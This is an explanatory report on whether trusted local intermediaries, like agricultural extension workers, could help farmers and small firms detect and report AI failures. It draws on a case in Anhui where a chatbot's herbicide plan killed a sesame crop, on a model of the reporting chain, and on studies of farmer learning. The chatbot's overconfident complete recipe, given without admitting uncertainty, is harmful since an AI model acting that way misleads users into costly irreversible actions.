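# Could extension-style local intermediaries help non-expert users detect and report AI failures?

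## How AI errors reach small users, and what extension workers do

Agricultural extension is organised teaching and advice that brings research to farmers and reports their problems back to researchers. The United States has had a national extension service since 1914, and many other countries have something similar, usually with paid field workers who visit farms. Farmers now also ask AI chatbots when to sow, what to spray and how much fertiliser to use, and small shops and firms use the same systems. Some of the answers are wrong, and the developer may never hear about an error unless the person who relied on the answer notices the damage, works out what caused it and tells somebody. One idea is to give these users a trusted local person, similar to an extension worker, who could help them notice, trace and report such errors.

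A small user here is a person or small organisation that relies on an AI system without technical staff to check it, such as a smallholder farmer or a shopkeeper. An AI failure is an output or action that is wrong or unsafe for the user's situation. A failure that causes harm, or nearly does, is also an incident. A local intermediary is any trusted person placed between users and distant institutions. Extension agents, who are paid field workers, are the obvious example, but lead farmers and village health workers also count.

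### A sesame field in Chuzhou

In July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, from Chuzhou in Anhui province, China, lost about 150 mu (10 hectares) of sesame after spraying it with herbicides that a chatbot had recommended. The story seems to have started with the Chinese outlet Litchi News. The earliest traceable copy is *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), which the newspaper New Express Daily (新快报) put online on 1 August with a credit to Litchi News.

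According to that report, Wu had come across the app more than a year earlier and asked it about everything, including when to spray and fertilise. At first he only half believed the answers, but they seemed sound, and in time he followed them. On 10 July he asked about his sesame, and the chatbot generated a full plan for killing weeds and insects from the air. The reporter read the chat log and found two herbicides, haloxyfop-P and fomesafen, and two insecticides. Wu sprayed the whole field by drone. The next day both the weeds and the seedlings were dying, and the seedlings were dying faster.

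Fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds in soybean fields. Sesame is also a broadleaf plant, according to a US Department of Agriculture classification cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops*. A farm-chemicals shop near Wu's fields told the reporter that fomesafen must not be used on sesame at all. An agricultural technician added that some other crops can tolerate it, but only if the farmer aims the spray at the weeds and keeps it off the rest of the field. So people nearby knew what was wrong with the plan, and the shop could easily have warned Wu.

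Wu's question was hard, which helps explain the failure. In *我国芝麻田杂草防控现状及建议*, 刘, 赵 and colleagues (2024) surveyed China's main sesame areas and found 86 weed species and 15 herbicides in use. Broadleaf weeds were a common problem, which the researchers attributed partly to a severe shortage of usable products. An honest answer might have been that no good spray existed for part of what Wu wanted, but the chatbot gave him a complete recipe.

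Wu thought that one sentence of caution in the plan would have saved him. Small print at the top of the app's chat did warn that AI output could contain errors and needed checking, but he had never noticed it. A plainer warning might not have worked either. OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, describes a person who asked the chatbot Doubao to identify wild mushrooms, received explicit warnings, ate a poisonous one anyway and suffered acute kidney failure. This is only one summary of one case, but it is some evidence against relying on warnings alone.

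The app company's customer service told the reporter that the software had no knowledge base of its own and combined public information from the internet. It said staff would look for the page behind the advice, register Wu's loss and pass the information on. The reporter had heard nothing more by publication. Later in August, *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), from the technology site IT Home (IT之家), put the expected loss at about 150,000 yuan, or 1,000 yuan per mu. It reported no further action by the company.

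The accounts disagree on several points. 新快报 and IT之家 both report that Wu came across the app "more than a year" before, while Tom's Hardware, working from a machine translation of a Taiwanese article, says he started a year ago. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) puts his first contact in 2025. These versions are nearly all compatible, and the difference affects only how long the app had been earning his trust with good answers. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* adds that he asked about weeds in his rice paddy before he asked about the sesame. An engineer trying to reproduce the failure would need that detail, since earlier questions in a conversation can shape later answers.

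The reports also differ on the diagnosis. In the earliest one, the chatbot named fomesafen as the culprit when Wu challenged it after the crop died; in Asia Business Daily's version, it said only that fomesafen may have been the cause. The Star reports that technicians inspected the fields. 新快报 mentions no inspection, only statements about the chemical from the shop and the technician. An inspection would be better evidence, because a general statement about a herbicide cannot rule out a second cause in a particular field. A second cause seems unlikely here, though, because a chemical known to kill crops was sprayed over everything and the plants died within a day.

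Even the product's identity is unsettled. 百姓关注, a Guizhou television channel's account, names it as Doubao in *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026). But *Incident 1654* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, describes the product and model as not publicly confirmed.

### From an error to a correction

Wu's loss reached the newspapers and at least two international databases. For it to lead to a correction, five things had to happen: he had to notice, find the right cause and tell someone, the message had to travel to somebody able to use it, and that somebody had to act. Each step matters only if the earlier ones succeeded, so the chance of a correction is a product of conditional probabilities:

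P(correction) = P(notice) × P(cause | notice) × P(tell | cause) × P(relay | tell) × P(act | relay)

The upright bar means "given", and each factor takes for granted all the steps before it, not just the last one.

- P(notice) is the chance that the user sees that something has gone wrong.
- P(cause | notice) is the chance that the user, perhaps with help, traces the trouble to the AI system's advice and not to the weather, the seed or a badly set sprayer. The opposite is misattribution, blaming the wrong cause for a bad result.
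- P(tell | cause) is the chance that the user then tells someone who could pass the matter on.
- P(relay | tell) is the chance that the message gets to an organisation able to do something, and that people there sort it from the rest with enough detail intact to be of use.
- P(act | relay) is the chance that this organisation corrects the system, blocks that kind of answer or warns other users.

Wu's problem was unusually easy to notice because his field died overnight, and the timing pointed to the spray. Most bad farm advice probably does less obvious harm. If a chatbot recommends a little too much fertiliser, or a variety that does slightly worse on local soil, the farmer gets a disappointing harvest, which could have many other causes. Wu also identified the spray as the cause partly by asking the same chatbot that had recommended it, and its second answer agreed with the shop and the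 technician. Users cannot count on that, since whatever caused the first error may cause another.

Wu took the problem to Litchi News, according to AI Incident Database. A reporter read the log, questioned a shop and a technician, and got an answer from customer service. Few small users will get this much help from a journalist, and the next farmer to lose a crop in the same way will be less newsworthy.

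Details get distorted as reports are relayed. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor whose entry *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026) turns 150 mu into 150 acres, making the field six times too large. The entry's text is labelled "AI generated". The machine translation behind the Tom's Hardware story turned fomesafen into "flusulfasulfaether", a name no agronomist could look up. A developer would want the product, the date, the exact question and the exact chemical. Wu's chat log contained the question and the chemical, and 百姓关注 sensibly advised farmers to keep such records, along with a list of what they sprayed, so that they can trace the cause and prove their claim.

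The OECD entry also shows that definitions of an incident differ. The OECD calls an event an incident if harm has happened and a hazard if harm is only possible, so the death of the sesame makes this case an incident. The definition given above includes near misses too. If a neighbour had stopped Wu when the drone was already loaded, that would have been an incident under the wider definition and presumably a hazard under the OECD's. Including near misses helps people learn from failures before crops die.

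The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, so a programme that trains farmers to observe well will correct no AI errors if developers ignore the reports they receive. The training may still save the neighbours' crops, a benefit the formula does not count. Doubling any one factor doubles the product, but a factor already close to one has no room to double. Help is therefore most useful at a step that is weak now and that help can improve, though a weak step may not be one that help can improve.

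The formula also describes one user and one failure, but a chatbot may give the same bad advice to many people, in which case one good report could be enough. The product of the first four factors, q, is the chance that a given user's experience ends as a usable report. If n users meet the same failure independently of each other, the chance that at least one report gets through is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which approaches 1 as n grows, even if q is small. Assuming independence is optimistic, because farmers in one district share crops, shops and habits, and if one of them would never think of complaining about an app, the others probably wouldn't either. The chatbot may also word its advice differently each time, so that nobody recognises that ten reports describe the same fault.

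A local agent who knows what healthy sesame looks like might raise the first factor, and one who knows herbicides might raise the second. But the agent also adds a step to reporting. Wu might have complained to the company directly, but now he would tell the agent, who would have to pass the complaint on. An agent who has already solved the farmer's problem may see no reason to report it. The net effect could be positive or negative.

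The formula does not include false alarms. A farmer may blame the chatbot for damage caused by rain and report it, and someone then has to spend time finding out that the report is mistaken. An intermediary who encourages every complaint could bring in more true reports, but also so many false ones that the true ones are hard to find.

### What extension is

The American extension service goes back to the Smith-Lever Act, which President Woodrow Wilson signed in 1914. Frazier (2025) summarizes this history in *A Smith-Lever Act for the AI Age?*. The Act built on the land-grant institutions, public universities such as Oregon State and Montana State, whose researchers had knowledge that farmers could use but mostly never saw. It required these universities to share their findings with people who were not students there, through the "giving of instruction and practical demonstrations in agriculture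 and home economics".

Demonstration is a central part of extension work because it lets a farmer see for himself whether a new method works on soil like his own, rather than having to trust a leaflet. Extension staff also build trust by being present locally. Frazier describes them going to community gatherings, seeking out farmers, starting clubs in schools and learning what their area needs.

The Act's statement of purpose, as he quotes it, covers only information going from the college to the farm. The flow of information back to the college depends more on practice. Stahl (2026), a crops educator with the University of Minnesota's extension service, gives a small example. Someone emailed her, under the subject line "Is any of this true", about a YouTube video that made sensational claims about research at one of the university's centres. She did not recognise the research and doubted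 the story from the start, but she checked with the colleague whom the video cited.

That exchange covers much of the chain above. A member of the public had a suspicion and knew whom to ask, and the person asked could reach someone with first-hand knowledge. The early steps could look much the same for a wrong answer from a chatbot, but the last step is harder to copy. Stahl had a named colleague to ask, while an extension agent in Anhui who wanted to know why an app recommended fomesafen for sesame would have had a customer service line.

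China also has an extension system, and Wu could have used it. After the story broke, journalists called 12316, Anhui's public advice line for farmers. According to 百姓关注, staff there said that specialists answer questions about diseases, pesticides and fertiliser by phone, that technicians from township extension stations can come and inspect the crop and soil, and that farmers can take samples to county centres for testing. Such testing is a reference check, a comparison with something known to be right. Wu could therefore have reached an intermediary by phone on 10 July, but Asia Business Daily reports that he followed the chatbot without checking further. A year of convenient and apparently good answers had given him little reason to call. Any scheme that relies on local advisers has to explain why users would consult them when the AI system sounds most confident.

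In many places the adviser is also hard to find. Koo, in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, writes that extension services support some 570 million small farmers worldwide but have weak institutions and poor reach. Where training is hard to get, people put their farming questions to ChatGPT, according to UC Weed Science's *Be Wary of Relying on Chat GPT for Agricultural Questions*, on the University of California's extension blog. Extension services are drawn to the same tools for reasons such as lower cost, wider reach and availability at any hour, which Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju (2025), in *Grounding AI in practice*, list among the promises of generative AI in farming. Small users may therefore rely on chatbots most heavily where there are fewest people to catch the mistakes.

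### A proposal for small businesses

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, wants to apply the extension model beyond farming. His January 2025 essay calls on Congress to create "AI Extension", in which public universities would send staff to small businesses as land-grant colleges sent staff to farms. He is mainly worried about competition. Large companies can pay employees to study AI, but a small shop cannot, and it may not be able to afford the paid versions of the best models. He also argues that most academic work on AI appears in forms that a shop owner cannot use.

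The staff would teach both useful applications, such as procurement and quicker hiring, and caution. Frazier wants owners to learn to judge AI products critically, recognise sellers who exaggerate what their tools can do, and distinguish an assistant, which responds to requests, from an agent, which acts by itself. He cites Amazon's experience with AI hiring tools, which can rank applicants higher for reasons other than their qualifications if the training data is unrepresentative.

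All this teaches owners, but the essay proposes no way for an owner, or the extension worker who visits her, to report that a tool has failed. That is a fair choice of scope given his aim, but it leaves out half of what extension does. An owner who learned to distrust a bad hiring tool would stop using it, but other owners nearby would have to discover the problem themselves.

It's also doubtful that lessons in judging products would have helped Wu much. He had, in a way, already judged his product over a year of use and found it good enough. On 10 July he needed to know whether one answer was right, which took knowledge of one herbicide and one crop. A township technician with no interest in AI would probably have known more about that than a general adviser on AI. But the technician may not know which details of a chat a developer needs, or where to send them. Frazier's network might still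 be useful for this, since its staff already visit small firms and have their trust. They could collect reports of failures if someone gave them the task and an address to write to.

### The question and the evidence for it

The question is whether a local intermediary would make an AI failure more likely to be corrected, at which steps, and by enough to justify the wages. No published trial appears to have tested the whole idea on AI failures. Most of the evidence is by analogy, from farmer field schools, where a group watches a crop together for a season; farmers who try out methods in front of their neighbours; health workers who report drug side effects; and villagers who watch for disease. In each case researchers measured pests, yields or illness, so applying the results to chatbots is an inference.

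Findings on how farmers learn to notice crop damage should apply fairly well to AI errors, because scorched sesame looks the same whether a chatbot or a cousin recommended the herbicide. Findings on how farmers identify the cause apply less well, because the farmer has to connect the damage to advice that came through a phone, perhaps weeks before, and may have no record of it. The inference is most doubtful for the later steps. A nurse can report a drug's side effect to an authority that exists partly to receive such reports. Wu's loss was filed with a customer service desk, and public reporting systems for AI are much newer than those for drugs.

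## Noticing a failure and finding its cause

People fail to notice an error and fail to find its cause for different reasons. A farmer may overlook evidence that has been in front of him for years, or he may study it carefully and still blame the wrong thing because rain, soil and luck also affect his harvest. Economists have studied both problems in the field, mostly with seaweed and fertiliser, but none of their experiments involved a chatbot.

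### Seaweed farmers who did not know their pod size

*Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) starts from the fact that nobody can watch everything. The farmer in its model has to set many inputs, such as spacing, timing and seedling size, without knowing which ones affect the harvest. For each input, he starts with a guess, π, of the probability that it matters. Watching an input takes effort, e. If he makes the effort, he sets the input deliberately and remembers the setting. Otherwise the setting varies at random and he doesn't remember it.

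If attention is free (e = 0), the farmer eventually sets every input correctly. If e is positive, he can get stuck. Suppose an input matters a great deal but his π for it is very low. He ignores it, so he does not know how he set it and cannot connect it with his good and bad harvests, and his π stays low. The loss can be arbitrarily large even if e is tiny, because it depends on how much the input matters, which he never learns.

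The farmer's own plots may already provide all the data he needs. Because he does not control the input he ignores, it varies from plot to plot, much as it would in an experiment. Hanna and colleagues prove that a short summary of those data, giving the best setting of each input and the average yield it produced, would be enough for him to set every input correctly. He needs someone to show him which of the existing data matter, but he doesn't need new data.

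More complicated technologies make this kind of oversight more likely. Let p be the chance that any given input matters, and q the chance that the farmer thinks it is likely to. With N independent inputs, the chance that he underrates at least one that matters is

1 − (pq + 1 − p)^N.

If p is 0.2 and q is 0.9, a farmer with 10 inputs has an 18% chance of underrating something important, and a farmer with 50 has a 64% chance. These values are illustrative, but they show how someone who judges each input well can still overlook something.

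The researchers tested the model in Nusa Penida, an Indonesian district where people have grown seaweed since the early 1980s. Farmers there cut seaweed from the last harvest into pieces called pods, tie them to lines in shallow water and harvest them 35 to 40 days later. The baseline survey covered 489 farmers, who had farmed seaweed for 18 years on average. Almost all could say how far apart they set their lines, but 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess at the best size.

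Next, 117 of these farmers took part in trials on their own plots. For 65 of them, the researchers sorted the pods that the farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and planted each group on separate lines. For the other 52, they planted pods of set weights and also tried two spacings. Based on the trial yields, the typical farmer in the sorting group could have expected about 7% more income by using only his best pod size, and the typical farmer in the weight group about 38% more. Nobody measured incomes afterwards. Farmers did watch spacing, and most already used the better of the two distances.

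The farmers helped with the planting and weighing and saw all the raw results, but taking part changed their practice very little. After the trial, participants' pods were about 2 grams smaller relative to the control group's, a difference that could easily be chance. Enumerators then gave each farmer a simple table of his own results, with the best size marked, and talked him through it. About two months later, participants' pods were 7 grams larger relative to the control group's, which averaged 95 grams. The share of participants who reported changing a technique was 16 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. About 11% of the control group reported a change.

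The 7-gram estimate is not very reliable. It is significant only at the 10% level, and a stricter analysis that compares each farmer with himself gives a p-value of 0.14. The evidence for a difference between the two visits is stronger (p = 0.003), and that difference is what matters for the theory. Averages may also understate the response, because some farmers received tables with advice to cut larger pods and others received advice to cut smaller ones. However, the farmers knew that a summary was coming, so they had less reason to study the raw results.

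The farmers could probably perceive the differences in pod size. A typical farmer's pods in the sorting group varied by 39 grams, roughly a third of their average weight, and people can feel much smaller differences than that. Most of the farmers were also literate, and they managed spacing well. The best explanation is still that they had never thought pod size was worth watching.

Something similar could happen with a chatbot's advice. A farmer who thinks all weedkillers are much alike will not notice which one the chatbot named, and if he thinks the wording of his question is unimportant, he won't remember it. Experience may even lead him to pay attention to the wrong things. Hanna and colleagues retell a story about farmers in northern India who had replaced their bullocks with tractors. The farmers neglected the air and oil filters, which had no equivalent in caring for bullocks. In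 cold weather they put blankets over the engines, as they presumably had with the animals, and this can make an engine overheat. Someone used to human advisers may similarly look for hesitation as a sign of doubt, but a chatbot may not hesitate.

### Blaming good fertiliser for bad harvests

Tobacco growers once complained to Tanzania's fertiliser regulator that a fake blended fertiliser had left their plants yellow and stunted. An officer travelled to the region, tested the fertiliser and found it was pure. Norton (2020) collected this story and others like it in interviews for a master's thesis, *Ambiguity and Credence Quality*. The growers had noticed the damage and reported it to an organisation that could act and did, and their only mistake was about the cause.

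Suspicion of this kind is common in Tanzania. In 2015 and 2016 researchers sent buyers posing as ordinary customers to every farm-supply shop in the Morogoro region, and laboratories in the United States and Kenya tested the urea they bought. Urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, should be 46% nitrogen by weight. *Restoring Trust* (Michelson, Magomba and Maertens, 2024) reports that fewer than 1% of the samples fell short, and those only trivially. Yet when the same team later surveyed farmers in the region, 77% had some doubt about the quality of urea in nearby markets. On average they expected two bags in ten to be bad.

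Farmers seem to have judged fertiliser partly by its appearance. IITA's *Research finds no basis for farmers’ negative perception*, a news item from an agricultural research institute, lists the signs that put them off: caking, powdering, discolouration, and bits of dirt or insects in the bag. Much of the fertiliser on sale did look bad, but its appearance was a poor guide to its nitrogen content. A summary of the same work by PEDL, a research programme on firms in poor countries, adds that market prices reflected neither nutrients nor appearance, so buyers could not judge quality by price either.

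A chatbot's answers may mislead users in the opposite direction. Good urea can look spoiled, while a wrong answer can be as fluent and well organised as a right one. In both cases users judge by appearance, which is a poor guide to whether the urea is good or the answer is right.

Doubts about quality lowered what the Tanzanian farmers would pay for urea. Norton held an auction with 348 of them in 2019. Each farmer named the most he would pay for a kilogram, and an enumerator then drew a random price. If the price was below his bid, he bought at that price, so he had no reason to bid anything but his true value. The farmers bid an average of 1,152 shillings for urea described as local and 1,687 shillings, or 46% more, for urea described as laboratory-tested and pure. All the bags held the same tested urea. Farmers who already trusted their local urea paid almost no premium for the test, so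 most of the extra money seems to have been for reassurance about quality.

*Misattribution prevents learning* (Hoel, Michelson and colleagues, 2024) argues that farmers don't learn from experience that the urea is good because good and bad fertiliser can lead to the same harvest. A farmer can therefore mistake bad luck or bad management for bad fertiliser. Economists call something an experience good if buyers learn its quality by using it, and a credence good if they may not know its quality even then. Hoel and colleagues argue that fertiliser is a credence good. Much of the advice chatbots give is probably a credence good too.

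### How much one harvest can tell a farmer

Real yields make the overlap easier to see. For *Lemon Technologies and Adoption* (2017), Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues grew maize on 450 plots at five Ugandan research stations. They diluted pure urea with sand to different strengths and assigned the mixtures to plots at random. With ordinary farmers' seed, their estimates imply about 4.2 tonnes per hectare from full-strength urea and 3.5 tonnes from urea with 31% of its nitrogen missing. But yields from plots with the same treatment had a standard deviation of 0.77 tonnes per hectare, more than the difference between good and diluted urea.

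Take a farmer who thinks, like the average farmer in Morogoro, that a bag has a 20% chance of being bad, and suppose that "bad" means diluted by 31%. He harvests exactly 3.5 tonnes, the average for diluted urea. Bayes' rule gives the probability he should now attach to a bad bag:

P(bad | harvest) = P(bad) × L(bad) / [P(bad) × L(bad) + P(good) × L(good)]

L stands for the likelihood of that harvest with each kind of bag. If yields follow a bell curve, 3.5 tonnes is at the peak of the curve for diluted urea, so set L(bad) to 1. For pure urea it is 0.7 tonnes below the peak, where the curve's height is exp(−0.7² / (2 × 0.77²)), or about 0.66 of the maximum. The result is

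0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.27.

So a harvest that looks exactly like what diluted urea would produce should raise his suspicion only from 20% to 27%. The table also includes a much worse harvest and a case in which the suspected bag contains no nitrogen.

| What a bad bag would be | Harvest (tonnes per hectare) | Chance of a bad bag before harvest | Chance after harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
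| 31% of nitrogen missing | 3.5 | 20% | 27% |
| 31% of nitrogen missing | 2.5 | 20% | 55% |
| All nitrogen missing | 2.0 | 20% | 94% |

One season is enough to detect a bag of sand, but it provides little evidence about a moderately weak product. A farmer would need about six harvests like the one in the first row to multiply the odds that a bag is bad by ten. Bold and colleagues used a fuller model, in which the farmer considers every possible degree of dilution and wants to know whether the fertiliser is profitable. In that model, he gets strong evidence after one round if more than 55% of the nitrogen is missing, but needs more than ten rounds at the average quality they found in shops.

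Even these figures are probably optimistic, because trained staff ran the plots under a single protocol. The standard deviation of yields was 29% of the average on trial plots with traditional seed and no fertiliser, but 70% in household surveys of Ugandan farms using traditional methods, pooled over several years.

The same arithmetic applies to bad advice about a good product. The recommended dose in the trials was 108 kilograms of urea per hectare. If a chatbot told a farmer to spread 75 kilograms of pure urea, his maize would get the same nitrogen as from the full dose of the diluted product, and presumably yield a similar harvest. He would lose about a sixth of his crop and have little reason to suspect the chatbot. The sesame in Chuzhou died overnight, so that failure was easier to notice, like the bag of sand.

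### Why more experience may not help

Farmers who used Bayes' rule correctly would eventually learn the truth, but those in the misattribution model do not, because they treat each harvest as stronger evidence than it is. Norton, a co-author of the 2024 paper, set out an early version of the model in his thesis. Farmers had told him in interviews that fertiliser was either good or bad. So the farmer in his model looks at his neighbours' fields and counts a harvest above some level as evidence of good fertiliser, counts one below some lower level as evidence of bad fertiliser, and ignores any in between.

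Suppose every bag on the market is pure and, for simplicity, that the farmer counts any harvest under 3.5 tonnes as proof of a bad bag. With the yields from Uganda, about 18% of harvests would fall below that cut-off by chance. If he starts with no opinion, his estimate of the share of good bags after m harvests, k of them above the cut-off, is (1 + k) / (2 + m). After 100 harvests with 82 above the cut-off, the estimate is 83/102, or 81%. More harvests would make him surer of a figure close to this one, even though the true share is 100%. His estimate is close to what farmers in Morogoro expected, which was two bad bags in ten, but that is partly luck, since a different cut-off would give a different share.

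In Norton's full model, the farmer holds several beliefs about the market at once and drops those that fit the evidence much worse than the best one, but he still fails to reach the truth. In simulations, subsidies, information campaigns and fertiliser advice for particular plots all improved the farmer's beliefs without fully correcting them.

Survey data on more than 1,300 Ugandan farmers provide some weak evidence from outside the model. Farmers in places with more variable rainfall over the previous 30 years thought that a smaller share of local fertiliser was good, as one would expect if farmers blame fertiliser for poor harvests caused by the weather. But these places also differ in many other ways, including how well local markets work, and Norton calls the result only suggestive.

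In a reporting scheme, the cut-off rule would catch about 50% of real failures (its sensitivity), since half of all harvests with diluted urea exceed 3.5 tonnes. The share of reports that turn out to be true (its positive predictive value) depends on how common bad bags are. If one bag in five were bad, about 41% of the farmers' complaints would be right, but fewer than 3% would be if one in a hundred were bad, which is closer to what the laboratories found in Morogoro. A chatbot that was usually right about farming could attract the same sort of false complaint, and the people sorting the complaints might reasonably stop reading them.

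### A university vouches for the urea

If farmers cannot learn the quality of urea from their harvests, someone could tell them. Michelson and colleagues tried this in a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns treatment at random to whole markets and villages rather than to individual farmers. They worked with Sokoine University of Agriculture, a public university that people in Morogoro know and trust. In about half of the region's 100 markets, the university's teams gave shops posters and pamphlets reporting that local urea had tested as good. The teams also held public meetings with government extension agents in villages near those markets, where they explained the results and answered questions. The study covered 148 villages and 1,479 farmers.

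The researchers phoned the farmers later in 2019. In the treated villages, farmers expected 0.6 fewer bad bags in every ten, a fall of about 30%. The share using urea rose by 10 percentage points, mostly among people who had never bought fertiliser before. The evidence from shop records is less clear. A standard analysis found no significant rise in urea sales, while a method better suited to data with a few very large sellers estimated an increase of nearly 5%.

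More than half of the treated farmers still had some concern afterwards, and opinions within villages diverged because some people changed their minds and others did not. The treatment had no significant effect on maize yields, although the researchers could measure these in only 29 villages and did not expect a quick change. They also lost a third of the farmers between the two surveys, but the losses were similar in treated and untreated villages and so probably did not cause the result.

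Still, this is a large response to one meeting and some printed material. Michelson and colleagues contrast it with other projects in which information alone did little, such as telling farmers which nutrients their soil lacked. They credit the university's reputation and the decision to inform whole villages at once. Their explanation is plausible, but the trial cannot confirm it because no villages got the same test results from a less trusted source. A trusted local intermediary might do as well as the university, or the laboratory results might have been persuasive whoever delivered them.

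The trial also dealt with only one kind of mistake. Farmers doubted urea that was good, and the university corrected them. Nobody tested whether farmers would get better at detecting a bad product, or whether they would stop using one if the university warned them. The farmers also didn't learn to judge urea for themselves. They took the university's word, and they might well have taken it even if the tests had been wrong. Someone who vouches for a chatbot because it gave good answers last year could increase its use in the same way.

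### Poor fertiliser in Uganda?

Bold and colleagues came to a very different conclusion about fertiliser in Uganda. They sent undercover shoppers to 129 shops in two maize-growing regions and bought 369 samples of urea. The samples contained 31.8% nitrogen on average, 31% less than they should have, and none was at full strength. Only 4% were missing more than half of their nitrogen, while 95% were missing between 10% and 50%. Bold and colleagues connect this pattern with the learning problem, arguing that sellers cannot get away with fertiliser that barely works because farmers soon find out, but that moderate dilution can go unnoticed for years.

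If the tests are right, Ugandan farmers had good reason to be suspicious. They expected 38% of the nitrogen to be missing, which is close to the laboratory's figure, although individual farmers disagreed widely, even around the same trading centre. But that similarity is weak support for the tests, because farmers in Morogoro were also suspicious and their urea was fine.

Differences between the two countries' markets could explain only part of the disagreement, because later tests in Uganda itself also contradict the original finding. Norton cites a report by the International Fertilizer Development Center that found little low-quality fertiliser there, and a 2019 report from the International Food Policy Research Institute that found no missing nutrients. The results may differ because of the shops and years sampled, storage and handling, or the laboratories. Michelson and colleagues doubt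 that diluting urea is feasible or profitable.

Bold and colleagues tested every sample three times to guard against laboratory error. They also confirmed that urea bought directly from a wholesaler had the full 46% nitrogen, so the low results from shops are hard to explain by a laboratory that read everything too low. Their maize trials show how dilution would affect a harvest, but not how diluted the urea in shops was, because the researchers used wholesale urea that they had diluted themselves. Michelson, Gourlay and Wollburg, in *Non-Labor Input Quality and Small Farms in Sub-Saharan Africa*, list measurement more generally among the main gaps in the evidence.

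On balance, later tests suggest that most urea in the region is good, but I don't think they refute the Ugandan result.

Either way, a farmer could not have told from his own maize which team of researchers was right. The dispute also shows the risk of relying on a single test, since competent researchers with laboratories have reached opposite conclusions about the same product.

### What a local intermediary would have to supply

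These studies suggest that an intermediary needs to show users what to look at and provide a reference check, and that regular, well-meaning visits alone would not be enough. The seaweed farmers already had someone with them while they weighed their pods, but this made little difference until somebody showed them the pattern.

A pointer seems to work best when it comes with evidence. Only about 10% of the seaweed farmers said they would change their methods on the recommendation of an NGO, the government or a friend, while about 40% said they would do so because of results from other plots. Hanna and colleagues used each farmer's own results, which may be even more persuasive. But they had to weigh around 300 pods per farmer, and no extension agent could collect that much data for every question a farmer asks a chatbot.

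Part of this work may be easier with chatbots, because a saved chat keeps the original question and answer even if the user paid little attention to them. By contrast, a seaweed farmer at harvest time can still see how far apart his pods are, but not how big they were originally. An intermediary could open the chat and go through the crop, the product, the dose and the date with the user. She would have to know which of these details matter, and that depends more on her knowledge of farming than of AI.

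The reference check separates real failures from false alarms. For some advice it is quick. A product label or an official list can show whether a pesticide is allowed on a crop, and an official fertiliser recommendation would show that 75 kilograms is too little where the standard dose is 108. The user can make these checks before he applies anything, so he doesn't have to judge the advice from a harvest that many other things also affect. Other advice has no such standard. If a chatbot suggests sowing a week early, nobody may know whether that was a mistake until the rains come, and perhaps not even then. In such cases the intermediary can offer only an opinion, though it may be better than the user's.

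She might also compare several users. Suppose ten farmers follow the same advice to use too little urea and their harvests average 3.5 tonnes. If the differences between their fields are independent, the calculation that gave 27% for one farmer gives about 94% for the ten together. But a drought that reduced every harvest by 0.7 tonnes would produce the same average even if the advice were good, so she would also need figures from neighbours who had used the standard dose. And if she shared the farmers' habit of blaming the product for every poor harvest, collecting more cases would make her more confident in that mistake.

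Intermediaries can also spread false suspicions. Michelson and colleagues looked into several newspaper articles about bad fertiliser in Tanzania and found that they were based on rumour rather than testing. A respected local adviser who passed on unchecked complaints about a chatbot could mislead her neighbours in the same way, and they would have more reason to believe her than a newspaper.

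## Farmer field schools: teaching groups to observe

The Tanzanian farmers who believed what a university told them about urea became no better at judging it themselves. A farmer field school tries to teach that kind of judgement. A group of farmers follows one crop for a season, studying it together every week and deciding what it needs. The facilitator is meant to ask more questions than he answers. By 2008, between 10 and 15 million people in at least 90 countries had graduated from such schools, according to the largest review of their effects, *Farmer Field Schools for Improving Farming Practices and Farmer Outcomes* (Waddington, Snilstveit and colleagues, 2014).

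### A morning in the rice field

A standard school has 20 to 25 members, who meet near their own plots. On a typical morning they split into small groups, and each group walks into the rice and examines some plants closely. The members count the insects that eat rice, and the spiders and other predators that eat those insects. They also note the weeds, any disease, the water and the weather. Then each group draws what it saw on a large sheet of paper. One member presents the drawing, and the others argue about questions such as whether there are enough spiders to keep the pests down and whether the crop is young enough to grow new leaves. At the end they decide whether to spray, and a week later they return to see how the plants have done.

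The method also requires two plots side by side. The group manages one by its own decisions and farms the other in the usual local way. Both plots get the same weather, so weather alone cannot explain a difference between the harvests, although better soil in one plot could.

Field schools began as a response to pesticide overuse. In the 1970s and 1980s, Asian governments promoted and subsidised pesticides so heavily that insects became resistant and rice crops suffered major outbreaks. Many insecticides also kill the pests' predators, so a field can have more pests a few weeks after spraying than it had before. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization introduced field schools in Indonesia in 1989 to teach integrated pest management, which relies on natural controls where possible and uses chemicals sparingly. Some lessons are simple rules, such as not spraying for the first 30 days after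 planting, or putting branches in the field for birds to perch on. Others take practice, such as telling harmful insects from useful ones.

Earlier extension programmes had mostly given every farmer the same recommendations. In a field school, the group checks advice such as "spray now" against the current state of the field before deciding whether to follow it. Someone with a chatbot's spraying plan has much the same task, but less room for error. A group that decides not to spray can change its mind at the next meeting, whereas Wu could not take the herbicide off his sesame. Besides inspecting his plants, he needed to check a reference, because healthy sesame shows no sign that fomesafen will kill it.

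### What the evaluations found

Waddington and colleagues screened more than 28,000 titles and abstracts and included 92 separate evaluations. None assigned farmers or villages to field schools at random. The reviewers judged none to have a low risk of bias and only 15 to have a medium risk, and based their main estimates on those 15. Their searches ended in October 2012, so the review does not cover later trials.

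| Outcome, compared with similar farmers elsewhere | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates' pesticide use | 23% lower | 39% to 3% lower | 8 |
| Graduates' pesticide use, wider set | 17% lower | 34% lower to 4% higher | 9 |
| Graduates' yields | 13% higher | 4% to 22% higher | 11 |
| Graduates' net revenue | 19% higher | 11% to 27% higher | 2 |
| Neighbours' pesticide use | 5% lower | 36% lower to 39% higher | 5 |
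| Neighbours' yields | 2% higher | 3% lower to 8% higher | 4 |

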